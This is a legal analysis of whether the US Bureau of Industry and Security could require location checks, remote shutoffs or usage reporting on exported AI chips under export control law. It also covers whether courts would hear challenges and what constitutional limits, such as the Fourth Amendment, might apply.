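BIS would probably win this case, especially if the chip can already perform the check and the exporter only has to turn it on. A condition that required a new circuit would be easier to challenge in court, because Nvidia would have to redesign a product line to make one sale and BIS would look much more like an engineering regulator.

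### A location check on every exported chip

To cover all exports, BIS would have to require a license for every destination, including Germany and Japan, and then exempt chips that can respond to location checks. ECRA allows both steps. However, BIS would have to explain why location checks on chips going to a close ally are necessary for national security or foreign policy, and why they justify the harm to American competitiveness.

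The narrow reading is a stronger objection to this rule. A designer with large foreign sales could not realistically give them all up, so the condition would work much like a design standard. A challenger would cite *West Virginia*, in which an agency used a familiar power to reshape an industry. But this rule would cost far less and apply only to exported chips, so Nvidia could keep selling a different version at home.

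The rule is more likely lawful than not, though BIS would have to draft it carefully. Requiring a license for chips without the feature would fit ECRA's wording. Ordering designers to include the feature would have almost the same practical effect, but BIS would have to identify its legal authority to issue such an order.

### A remote shutoff

BIS might require exported chips to stop working when it sends a command. The rule would rely on its power to set license conditions, but a court could find that a shutoff differs in kind from refusing a license, as tariffs differ from a ban on imports. A shutoff disables equipment that someone has already bought, perhaps years after a lawful delivery, whereas refusing a license only prevents a shipment.

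A chip that stopped working only when moved to China without permission would enforce ECRA's controls on transfers after delivery. If BIS could disable a chip for any reason, such as a trade dispute with Malaysia, the feature would not be enforcing those controls. The broad reading provides no obvious basis for distinguishing these cases unless BIS must tie each condition to a transfer that ECRA lets it control.

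A shutoff would also put much more money at stake than a location check. Even at $25,000 each, roughly the price of the older H100, the 879,000 chips the government had approved for China by May 2026 would be worth about $22 billion. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett might well want clear authorization from Congress before letting an agency disable property on that scale. BIS could defend a shutoff that responds to illegal diversion, though with real legal risk, but an unlimited power to disable chips would probably fail in court.

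### Usage reporting on every chip sold anywhere

The most ambitious rule would require every advanced chip to report what it is computing, including chips that never leave the United States. BIS has no export license to refuse for chips that stay in the country, so the broad reading does not help it regulate them. It would have to rely on its power to "require measures for compliance" or on the last clause of ECRA's list, which allows other necessary actions.

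*Learning Resources* suggests that ECRA's clause on necessary actions is too weak to let BIS prescribe a chip's design. The government had cited an older case that upheld import fees under Section 232, the law behind the 2026 chip tariff. The Court distinguished Section 232 partly because it lets the President take whatever action he "deems necessary" to adjust imports. It called those words sweeping and found nothing like them in IEEPA. ECRA's clause falls between the two statutes. It covers actions that are necessary, not those BIS deems necessary, so a judge has more room to disagree with BIS than with the President under Section 232.

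All four clues would count against BIS. It has never used ECRA this way or told Congress that it could, it has no expertise in supervising domestic computing, and it would be relying on supporting provisions. A report on what a chip is computing also has less to do with exports than a report on its location. The FCC lost the broadcast flag case on a similar theory, even though its rule was easier to defend. A court would almost certainly strike down the domestic part of the rule, though BIS might save the part that applied to exports by rewriting it as a license condition.

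### What the Chip Security Act's fate would imply

Courts sometimes interpret an old statute in light of what Congress does later. The leading example is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). In 1996, the Food and Drug Administration had decided that it could regulate cigarettes because nicotine was a drug. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, while the agency repeatedly told Congress that the agency had no such power. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that those laws had effectively confirmed the agency's earlier position.

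If the Chip Security Act passes, Commerce will not need ECRA to require location checks on exported chips. The dispute over ECRA would then matter mainly for stronger measures, such as shutoffs, or for checks that Commerce imposed outside the new act's procedures. A chip company would argue, as the tobacco companies did, that Congress had already passed a specific law on the subject and that BIS could not use an older, general law to go further.

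The comparison with tobacco is weak in two ways. First, BIS has never told Congress that ECRA excludes on-chip features, and its officials' objections in 2024 were practical. Second, the Court thought that the drug laws would have forced the FDA to ban cigarettes, which Congress had plainly decided to keep legal. A location check imposed under ECRA would not defeat the Chip Security Act in that way. The Act's June 2026 text, now before Congress, builds on ECRA by using its penalties and allowing a waiver only if ECRA's own powers have proved inadequate against rival foreign chips.

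The savings clause in the same text mentions only "other enforcement authority." But the amendment also uses "Enforcement authority" as the heading for Commerce's powers to track chips and demand information, so the phrase seems to cover monitoring as well as fines. BIS could argue that its existing monitoring powers under ECRA would survive, though perhaps not its power to write license conditions. A short clause preserving all of BIS's authority under ECRA would remove most of the doubt.

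If the Chip Security Act fails, a court should infer very little from that. In *Brown & Williamson* the Court said it was not relying on the bills Congress had rejected, and Roberts gave failed bills little weight in the digital tuner case. In *West Virginia*, however, he counted Congress's repeated rejection of similar programs against the agency. The Chip Security Act has a different history, since a House committee approved it unanimously and it could still fail because of an unrelated dispute.

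What BIS does before a new law passes can also affect how a court reads that law. The FDA lost partly because it had spent decades denying that it had the power it later claimed. If BIS required a location check in even a few licenses before the act passed, it could later argue that Congress had known of the practice and left it alone. BIS has little time to do this, because the defense bill is close to a vote.

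## Which chips export law can reach

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach a condition to a chip only when somebody needs its permission to ship the chip, sell it or put it to a new use. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) determine in two steps when permission is needed. First, *Part 734* identifies the goods that are "subject to the EAR", which include everything in the United States, everything of US origin anywhere, and foreign-made goods with certain US connections. Other parts of the EAR then specify which exports, reexports and in-country transfers of those goods need a license. Many of these transactions, such as an ordinary sale to Germany, need no license, so BIS cannot attach a condition to them.

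### Chips made abroad to US designs

A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan may reach its buyer without entering the United States. The EAR covers some foreign-made goods based on their US content, generally when controlled US parts exceed 25% of the value. That test would not cover a chip that TSMC made and packaged in Taiwan without US parts.

The foreign direct product rule covers such a chip because of the technology and tools behind it. For a shipment from Taiwan to a Malaysian company, the analysis runs as follows:

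1. The chip must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Nvidia's design data and the American machines in TSMC's factories probably satisfy both versions of the test.
2. The chip must be of a listed kind, as the H200 is.
3. The rule must cover the destination. The version for AI chips now applies worldwide.
4. A license requirement must apply to the shipment. For most buyers in Malaysia, one has applied since November 2026.

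The third step used to exclude many more shipments. In October 2022 the rule covered AI chips going to China or to certain Chinese entities, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS kept the extension when it rescinded that rule. The chip also remains covered after a Taiwanese company builds it into a server, according to National Law Review. BIS could therefore require a location check as a condition of the shipment to Malaysia, even though neither the chip nor the server had ever been in the United States.

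The rule can also cover chips that foreign companies design, if a factory makes them with the listed US tools. Since November 2026, a foundry has needed a license to ship certain advanced chips anywhere unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". Designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, according to Holland & Knight, so they depend on individual approval. BIS could in principle make a governance feature a condition of approval, which would directly pressure the company that decides what the chip contains. At present, BIS screens designers mainly by where they and their parent companies are located.

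ECRA leaves some room to challenge the foreign direct product rule. The statute covers items subject to US jurisdiction but doesn't specify how much American technology brings a foreign chip under that jurisdiction, and after *Loper Bright* a court would decide that for itself. Companies have so far tended to settle. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over about $72 million of foreign-made goods it had sent to Huawei from outside the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The settlement is good evidence that the rule works in practice, but it did not test the rule in court.

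### Chips already abroad

Suppose a Malaysian company received 1,000 chips in 2025, when it needed no license. BIS can set terms if the company sends them on to Indonesia or sells them to another company in Malaysia, and it punishes transfers made entirely abroad. The German engineering company Exyte had to pay $1.5 million over transfers inside China to the chipmaker SMIC, according to JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers*.

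A change in what the chips are used for can also count as an in-country transfer, even if the chips do not move. BIS relied on this in its November 2026 rule, which requires authorization when a data center begins providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

But if the Malaysian company keeps its chips and continues using them for the same customers, it does nothing that ECRA regulates, so BIS cannot order it to add a location check. BIS would need a new transaction, and a firmware update might provide one.

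A recent settlement makes this more plausible. Lambda Research, an American company that sells optical design software, sent 54 automatic updates to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary and to SiCarrier, a Chinese company, while both were on the Entity List, the US export blacklist. BIS treated each update as a separate export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). Seven of the updates went to SiCarrier under software licenses it had obtained before BIS blacklisted it. Lambda accepted a $2 million penalty, which BIS suspended and will waive if Lambda complies with the settlement.

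By the same reasoning, Nvidia exports firmware whenever it sends an update from the United States to Malaysia. However, Lambda needed permission because its customers were on the Entity List. For a Malaysian operator not on the list, BIS would first have to make sure that the firmware itself required a license. It could then license only versions that included a location check. An operator could respond by keeping its old firmware, perhaps for years, but it would then miss security fixes, which would work against a policy meant to make chips more secure.

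### Whether renewing a digital license is an export

Chips with expiring digital licenses would give BIS more to regulate, because they stop running unless someone supplies a new file. In December 2024 BIS clarified how export controls apply to software keys, the codes that let a customer use software or hardware. The clarification expressly covers keys that renew an existing license to use hardware. A key needs export authorization if the hardware it unlocks does.

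The license file in Petrie's design closely fits that description. If Nvidia sent the file from California to Kuala Lumpur, that would also be an export under ECRA, because the file would leave the country. Renewal would therefore probably be a controlled export, but whether it needed an export license would depend on where the chip was and how it got there.

| The chip | Would Nvidia need authorization to send a renewal? |
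|---|---|
| In Malaysia, under an export license that is still valid | The existing license covers the renewal unless its terms exclude keys |
| In Malaysia, under an export license that has expired | Yes |
| In Malaysia with a local owner, delivered before BIS required a license | Yes, because the new requirement also applies to later keys |
| In Germany, with an ordinary customer | No |
| In Ohio, with the key sent from California | No, because nothing leaves the country |

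There is some doubt about how renewal keys for AI chips would be classified. BIS classifies a hardware key under the matching software entry on the control list. Its example is encryption equipment, which has an obvious match. The match for AI chips is less obvious, since the nearest software entry mainly covers programs for developing and producing chips. But BIS clarified how keys are classified in order to prevent unauthorized access to controlled hardware, so it would be odd if renewal keys for AI chips went uncontrolled for lack of an obvious match.

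The third row of the table matters most for enforcement. An ordinary sale involves one export that BIS can regulate, while a chip that needs a new file every week involves about 52 a year. If BIS tightened its rules on a country or blacklisted an owner, chips already delivered would run out of authorized computing time.

However, the clarification applies only where a key exists, and it does not require Nvidia to build chips that need one. BIS also kept its older policies, which vary by product, for keys that unlock dormant features. A code that switched on an unused location check in a working chip might be such a key, so the December 2024 rule does not settle how BIS would treat it.

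### Chips abroad that customers rent remotely

A company in Beijing can remotely use a chip located in Malaysia. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing power remotely was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After the United States restricted chip sales to China, Chinese companies rented access to chips they could not buy, and several Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of AI chips.

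Renting out a chip's computing time can be argued to be an export because the customer gets the computing power that makes the chip worth controlling. ECRA's text supports the opposite view, since it defines an export as sending an item out of the country and an item as a commodity, software or technology. Someone who rents computing time receives none of these from the provider. The customer may later download a trained AI model, but BIS abolished its separate control on model weights in November 2026.

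The House of Representatives tried to resolve the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* gives the vote as 369–22. The bill would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under ECRA. It has not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it first. BIS's support for the bill makes it harder for the agency to argue that it already had this power.

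It went ahead without the bill. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists the resulting rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, as Federal Register document 2026-23529. It took effect on November 19, 2026. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that the chips are going to a foreign data center that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold adds up the chips available to all such companies at a data center:

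12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 TPP per H100 ≈ 758 chips

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips are enough. Data centers that share work over a network count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting its chips among buildings.

"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the prohibited use is occurring or will occur. A seller must collect information about how the data center screens its own customers, including who owns them. If the data center will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping. Systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social media do, are excluded if someone reports the arrangement to BIS.

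The rule has a firm legal basis for new shipments, because BIS is controlling an export based on its intended use. It also has reasonable support in ECRA when an operator changes the use of chips it already has. Its basis is weakest for an operator whose data center was already serving Chinese companies before November 19 and who wants to continue. That operator must obtain a license by about February 17, 2027, despite neither shipping chips nor changing their use. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition the license would lift. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that operators who miss the deadline would be cut off from future chips, and BIS may have to rely on that threat.

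BIS also makes a bolder argument, based on a 2023 rule that required a license for chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China. It now interprets those words to include a data center that devotes more than half its computing power to such a company. On this reading, some rentals have been illegal for three years, and BIS has told violators to report themselves. But in May 2025, BIS described supplying cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, which would be an odd way to describe something its rules already prohibited. A company that relied on the 2009 advice would have a good argument that BIS had not given fair notice.

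The November rule does not require any on-chip features, but it gives BIS more opportunities to require them. A data center in Germany or Japan needs a license if it serves enough Chinese customers, even though ordinary sales to those countries need none. BIS reviews these applications case by case and could demand usage reports as a license condition. A location check would not help much, because the chips are already where they are supposed to be. A tamper-resistant meter could measure how much the chips were computing, but BIS would still need the operator's records to learn which customers were using them.

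### Chips inside the United States

BIS has less power over chips inside the United States than the phrase "subject to the EAR" suggests. The phrase covers every chip in the country, even one passing through on its way from Taiwan to Brazil. But when Nvidia sells a chip to a data center in Ohio, the sale is not an export, because the chip does not leave the country. It is also not a reexport or an in-country transfer, because ECRA defines both as happening only abroad.

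The same gap affects remote access. National Law Review concludes that the November rule does not cover computing power rented from an American data center. A Chinese company would trigger the rule by renting 758 H100s in Malaysia but not by renting them in Ohio. The Remote Access Security Act could change this because it would regulate the foreign customer's access rather than the chip's movement. It would still not reach a data center with only American customers.

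Export law does apply to some activities inside the United States. Nvidia might need a license to show an engineer from China the design of a new chip or the source code for its firmware, because export law treats such a release as a "deemed export." BIS could require Nvidia to keep those files secure as a condition of the license, but it would have trouble justifying a condition that Nvidia put a location check in every chip it sells. The deemed export rule does not normally cover foreign customers who only run programs on an American chip, because they do not receive its design or source code.

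BIS's power over what Americans do is also narrow. In October 2022 BIS used it to restrict Americans' support for advanced chip production in China. In July 2024 it proposed controls on support for a wider range of foreign military, intelligence and security bodies, as Mondaq's *Significant New U.S. Person And Other Export Controls Proposed* explains. These controls depend more on whom an American is helping than on where the chip is. If a cloud company in Ohio knowingly ran programs for a foreign military intelligence service, it might need a license, and BIS could require monitoring as a condition. The company would not need that license to serve a hospital in Cleveland.

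A domestic seller can also break export law by selling chips that it knows the buyer will smuggle abroad. This gives sellers a reason to check their customers and perhaps to want location data, but it does not require an honest seller to change its product. To require a feature on all domestic chips, the government would need another source of authority, such as the defense and purchasing powers discussed above. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would not provide that authority.

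### When foreign law gets in the way

A chip abroad is also subject to the law of the country where it runs. The EAR expressly leaves obligations under foreign law in place, so US rules could require an operator to send location reports that local law forbids. BIS could withhold future chips from an operator that obeyed local law, but it could not authorize the operator to break that law.

A government may react strongly to a chip feature before it exists, as China's did. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. It cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and issued its public statement against kill switches within days. The summons showed that Nvidia could lose Chinese sales over an American proposal for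 location checks before Congress had voted on it. The summons did not establish that the H20 contained anything harmful.

Chinese law could also block the reports. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organizations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A usage report sent to BIS could easily fall under that ban. Whether the ban covers a location check is less clear, because the landmark server measures the delay itself and the operator hands over no stored records. A Chinese regulator could reject that distinction, so an operator would be unwise to rely on it without approval.

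European rules pose a smaller problem. A chip's location in a Frankfurt data center is not usually personal data, so privacy law would often not apply. But the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' access to non-personal data when that access would conflict with EU or member state law. Detailed usage reports would be harder to reconcile with that duty than a monthly confirmation that a chip is still in Germany.

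BIS could avoid some conflicts by collecting less data. A landmark server inside Malaysia could test the chips there and send BIS only a pass or fail result. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use. BIS might therefore get some of the information it needs from the Malaysian government. Digital licenses need not send any data out of the country, but a government that fears remote shutdown would probably object to them more than to a location check.

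## Whether a court would hear a challenge

A company that thought the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no power to require a location check would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful agency rules. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), however, rules out most such suits. Companies can still sue on a few other grounds, but these are so narrow that BIS could keep a legally doubtful license condition in force for years.

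### ECRA's exemption from the APA

Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts "the functions exercised under" ECRA from nearly all of the APA. BIS can therefore put a rule into effect without first proposing it and taking comments. More importantly, companies cannot use the APA's review provisions, which direct courts to set aside decisions that are unreasonable or exceed an agency's authority. Congress may learn of a chip requirement before companies do, because the President must notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations.

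The exemption dates from 1949, when a Senate committee justified it by describing export controls as temporary and closely tied to foreign policy. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, called the exemption unnecessary and urged Congress to repeal it. Congress instead kept it in ECRA, which has no expiry date.

The exemption also makes *Loper Bright* less useful to a challenger, because that decision rests on the APA's review provisions, which do not apply to ECRA.

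### Claims that BIS plainly exceeded its powers

Courts stopped officials from acting without legal authority long before the APA, and they still can. Lawyers call this ultra vires ("beyond the powers") review. For a company challenging export controls, the most helpful precedent is *Dart v. United States of America* (1988), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

The Commerce Department had accused William Dart of conspiring to ship two machines for polishing silicon wafers to Czechoslovakia without licenses. An administrative law judge, who hears cases inside an agency, cleared him after five days of hearings. A Commerce official then overturned that decision, fined Dart $150,000 and barred him from exporting for 15 years. The export statute at the time let the department "affirm, modify, or vacate" the judge's decision. The court held that these powers did not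 include reversing the decision, and it threw out the fine and the export ban.

That statute had an APA exemption much like ECRA's. The court reviewed the case anyway, reasoning that Congress had mainly wanted to avoid large numbers of lawsuits, whereas courts would need to settle the meaning of "modify" only once. It added that the exemption would not prevent review if the head of the Veterans' Administration issued oil drilling permits.

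Courts could also settle in a single ruling whether the word "conditions" in ECRA covers a chip's design. But Dart could point to a list of three permitted actions and show that the department had taken a fourth. ECRA does not list the permitted conditions, so a chip company could not point to an equally clear violation.

In July 2022 the same court set a much more demanding standard in two ECRA cases. FedEx had paid $370,000 and later $500,000 to settle charges that it had helped customers ship goods without the required licenses. It then sued over BIS's position that a carrier could be liable without knowing that a shipment was illegal. FedEx argued that the ordinary standard of review should apply because ECRA rules out review under the APA but not all review. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). It held that FedEx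 could not meet the required standard, which was to show that BIS had "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand."

The D.C. Circuit decided *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) eleven days later. BIS had put Changji, a textile company with a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, which the company denied. The ECRA provision that requires such a list refers to a paragraph about weapons, terrorism and similar threats. Human rights appear only in a different paragraph of the statute's aims, so Changji argued that BIS could not list a company for human rights abuses.

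The court held that BIS's decision fell comfortably within the last clause in ECRA's list of Commerce's powers, which allows other necessary actions that the law does not prohibit. Changji had to identify a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute, and silence about human rights was not one. The judges also gave BIS extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

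Changji also pointed to a pending bill that would have expressly added human rights abuses to the grounds for listing, and argued that Congress would not need the bill if BIS already had the power. The court answered that a new law can settle a dispute, or require an agency to do something it was already allowed to do. The Chip Security Act would do both for location checks, so this reasoning would help BIS if a chip company cited the bill as proof that ECRA does not already authorize BIS to require them.

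Before 2025, a company might have hoped for a friendlier hearing in the federal appeals court in New Orleans. That court had used ultra vires review to hear objections from Texas and a local business to a license for a private nuclear waste site. The Supreme Court reversed the decision 6–3 in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The challengers argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing power did not extend to private storage away from a reactor. The Court said they had dressed up "a typical statutory-authority argument" as an ultra vires claim. It repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in football that rarely succeeds.

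A claim that the power to set license conditions does not extend to chip design looks very similar. The decision also rested on other grounds, including that the challengers had another way to get review, which an exporter usually lacks under ECRA. But its account of ultra vires review was general, and *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts thought the decision might make other executive actions harder to challenge.

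### How the standard changes the odds

BIS would probably win a case about a location check required by a single license even under ordinary review, and a challenge under the ultra vires standard would have almost no chance. BIS would also have much better odds of defending a check on every exported chip under that standard than under ordinary review. A company could argue that BIS had misjudged the effect on American competitiveness, but a court would be unlikely to treat that as a violation of a clear prohibition.

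The major questions doctrine might also be much less useful to challengers. Under that doctrine, a court considers whether Congress clearly granted a power, but in ultra vires review it considers whether the agency violated a clear limit. A company challenging a remote shutoff could persuade a judge that Congress had never clearly authorized one and still lose, because ECRA does not forbid shutoffs.

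The outcome is harder to predict for a chip sold to a data center in Ohio. Under ordinary review, a court would almost certainly strike down a usage-reporting requirement that relied on ECRA. Under the ultra vires standard, BIS could cite *Changji*'s generous reading of the clause on necessary actions. The company's best reply would be that regulating a domestic sale is not a "function" under ECRA, so the exemption from the APA does not apply.

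FedEx made a version of that argument in one sentence of a footnote. The D.C. Circuit treated it as a restatement of the company's main claim and said that FedEx had raised it too briefly anyway. The argument would be stronger against a domestic rule, because FedEx's case clearly concerned exports. It also resembles the court's example of the oil drilling permits. A challenger would still have the better case, but BIS would have a real chance of winning.

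A company would have even less protection if BIS broke its own rules. Suppose a regulation let chips in a Malaysian data center go 30 days without responding to a location check, but BIS suspended the operator after 10 days. The operator might not be able to challenge the suspension as ultra vires. In *Changji*, the D.C. Circuit doubted that ultra vires review covers violations of an agency's own regulations, because such a violation does not show that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

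Courts do hear constitutional claims. In the FedEx case, a trial judge considered and rejected the company's claim that BIS had denied it due process.

### Defenses in a penalty case

A company could also violate the condition and contest its legality when BIS sought a penalty. The U.S. Code requires BIS to offer a formal agency hearing before imposing a civil penalty, but ECRA does not expressly provide for court review afterward. The clause on penalties for joining foreign boycotts, passed at the same time, does (U.S. Code). The government would argue that Congress deliberately left court review out of the export clause.

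The previous export statute did allow an appeal, but the U.S. Court of Appeals in Washington held in 1994 that a company could contest only whether it was liable, not the size of the sanction.

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) might give companies another way to challenge a license condition in court. The Securities and Exchange Commission had used an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud. The Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury trial, because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud. If the same right applied to export fines, BIS would have to seek them in federal court, where a company could ask the judge to decide whether the condition was lawful.

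However, the Court in *Jarkesy* kept an exception for "public rights," matters that Congress may leave to agencies, such as immigration and tariffs. Permission to export looks much closer to these than to a private dispute over fraud, so a company accused of shipping chips without a license would probably lose a *Jarkesy* argument. A company accused of falsely certifying that its chips had a location check would have a better argument, since that charge resembles fraud.

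The decision probably does not affect BIS's power to revoke licenses or ban a company from exporting, because neither is a fine. Both are more serious threats to a chip designer than a fine.

A criminal defendant gets a jury and can argue that the rule is invalid. But a conviction can mean prison, so few executives would volunteer to test a rule this way. Courts have also rejected defendants' arguments that export rules were unconstitutionally vague, in a series of cases that Cremean collects.

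### Requirements under other laws

A company would find it easier to challenge a requirement based on the Defense Production Act (DPA), because the DPA leaves the APA's judicial review provisions in place. Section 709 exempts DPA regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but substitutes a comment period of at least 30 days, which the government can waive in urgent cases. If BIS used the DPA to make chip owners install usage meters, a court could decide under ordinary APA review whether the DPA allowed it.

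The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has no APA exemption like ECRA's. Companies cannot use the APA to sue over the President's own orders, because he is not an agency, but they can sue the department that carries them out. Judges relied partly on the APA when they blocked the TikTok restrictions in 2020. A suit over an import ban would probably go to the Court of International Trade, where importers won an early ruling against the IEEPA tariffs in 2025. The importers had to show only that the statute did not authorize tariffs, not that the President had violated a clear prohibition.

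The rules on technology linked to foreign adversaries rest mainly on IEEPA, so ordinary court review is also available for them. BIS runs both those rules and export controls, so it could face close scrutiny or very little, depending on which law it cited. Because ECRA brings less scrutiny, BIS has a reason to rely on it whenever it plausibly can.

The government may still try to skip public comment under these other laws. The APA exempts foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking procedures, and in March 2025 the State Department declared that trade across US borders is such a function. Lawyers interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025) expected the courts to decide for themselves whether it is.

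### Public consultation under the Chip Security Act

The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, in the amendment before the U.S. Congress, would require a public rulemaking process but remove the usual means of enforcing it. Commerce would have to publish a proposal, ask for public feedback and issue its final rule after "robust consultation with the public." But a later paragraph applies ECRA's exemption from the APA to the new act as well.

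If Commerce issued a final rule without publishing a proposal, a company could argue that the department had disobeyed a specific command, which is the kind of error that ultra vires review covers. If Commerce instead published a proposal, allowed ten days for comments and ignored them all, a court applying the APA could strike down the rule because the agency had not answered serious objections. But the bill lets the Secretary decide what manner of consultation is appropriate, so a company would have little basis for a challenge.

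The one-year deadline for the final rule would be hard to enforce because chip companies would not sue to get a rule they opposed, and advocacy groups that wanted the rule would struggle to show that the delay had injured them in a way courts recognize. Pressure from Congress would probably matter more than the threat of a lawsuit.

The bill would nonetheless give companies clearer limits to cite than ECRA does, because it ties the first requirement to Commerce's recommendations. If the department recommended audits and then ordered location checks on every exported chip, a company could point to words in the statute that the order violated.

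### Who would sue

Nvidia and AMD have the most obvious grounds to sue, since they would have to change their products or lose sales. They also risk the most by suing, because BIS decides their license applications. BIS could respond by taking longer over an application, adding conditions or sending an "is informed" letter requiring licenses for more sales. The companies could not challenge those decisions under the APA. They could claim that BIS was unconstitutionally punishing them for suing, but that would be hard to prove because officials have many legitimate reasons to delay a chip sale.

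The companies' past behavior suggests they would be cautious about suing. Both agreed to the government's demand for a share of their revenue from chip sales to China instead of challenging it in court. Companies that settle with BIS may also give up their right to contest the outcome, as FedEx did twice. FedEx later sued over BIS's general policy, but it mainly delivers parcels and does not depend on BIS's approval for each new product.

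A trade association could sue on its members' behalf, which would make retaliation against any one of them less likely. Manufacturers sued through a trade association in the digital tuner case. The Semiconductor Industry Association would have to identify at least one member that the rule harmed. Its members might also disagree about whether to sue. A company with a working location check, for example, might welcome a rule that forced its rivals to build one.

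Foreign data centers could also try to sue, since the court in *Changji* considered a Chinese company's claims on their merits. But an operator in Malaysia that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips depends on BIS almost as much as Nvidia does, so it may be reluctant to bring a case.

An American cloud company that serves only domestic customers needs no export licenses, so it has much less to fear from BIS. It would be a likely plaintiff if BIS tried to require features on chips that never leave the country. BIS would therefore be most likely to face a lawsuit over this domestic requirement, which has the weakest legal basis. Exporters might accept a legally doubtful license condition without challenging it in court.

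## Constitutional limits on a mandate

Congress can give BIS the power to require a feature if BIS lacks it, but it cannot grant a power that the Constitution denies to the whole federal government. A company could bring a constitutional claim against the Chip Security Act as well as a BIS rule, and ECRA's exemption from the APA would not keep that claim out of court. Apart from the Export Clause and the limits on delegation, the most important protections are in the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments. They are a minor obstacle to a simple location check but a serious one to a rule that lets officials monitor what chips compute or switch them off.

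### Whether locating a chip is a search

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court held that police conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car, because they physically intruded on his property to get information. The government also conducts a search when it invades an expectation of privacy that society considers reasonable. On that ground, the Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that obtaining seven days of a suspect's location records from his phone company was a search.

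In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to two hours of location data. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google identify phones near the bank from records that located each phone to within about 20 meters about every two minutes. The Court rejected the government's arguments that two hours was too short to count and that users had given up their privacy by sharing the data with Google.

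A chip company could use the first part of that ruling. A location check may place a chip only within 1,000 km of a server, which is far less precise than Google's records. But the Court said the amendment applies whatever "the quality or quantity of information" the government obtains, so the government would be unwise to rely on that imprecision alone.

Its better argument is that locating a chip does not reveal a person's movements. The Court was worried about phone tracking because a phone follows its owner into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters, whereas a chip sits in a server rack. The chip's owner can also hardly expect to hide which country it is in from the agency that licensed its shipment there.

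*United States v. Karo* (1984) supports this distinction. Drug agents tracked a can of ether with a radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that monitoring the can inside a private house was a search, but that learning it was somewhere in a storage warehouse was not, because the beeper did not show which locker held it. Similarly, a check that shows a chip is in Malaysia is easier to defend than one that identifies its rack or user.

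It also matters whether a chip already has the feature when a company buys it. In *Jones*, the Court distinguished *Karo* partly because Karo had accepted the can with the beeper already inside. A company that buys a new chip with a location check is in much the same position. If BIS ordered a company to install the check on chips it already owned, the company could cite *Jones*, though a court might doubt that a software update is a physical intrusion. The company could also argue that forced installation is a seizure as well as a search, as the Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* argues about requiring owners to attach trackers to fishing boats.

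The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so Nvidia can require its customers to run the Fleet Intelligence software without raising a constitutional question. That would change if BIS made the software a license condition. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others.

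### Inspecting what a chip computes

The least intrusive usage report would give a chip's total computing time, much as an electricity meter gives a building's consumption. A report on training data or customers' requests would be much more like reading a user's files. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A hospital that analyzes patient records on rented chips could make the same argument about its data.

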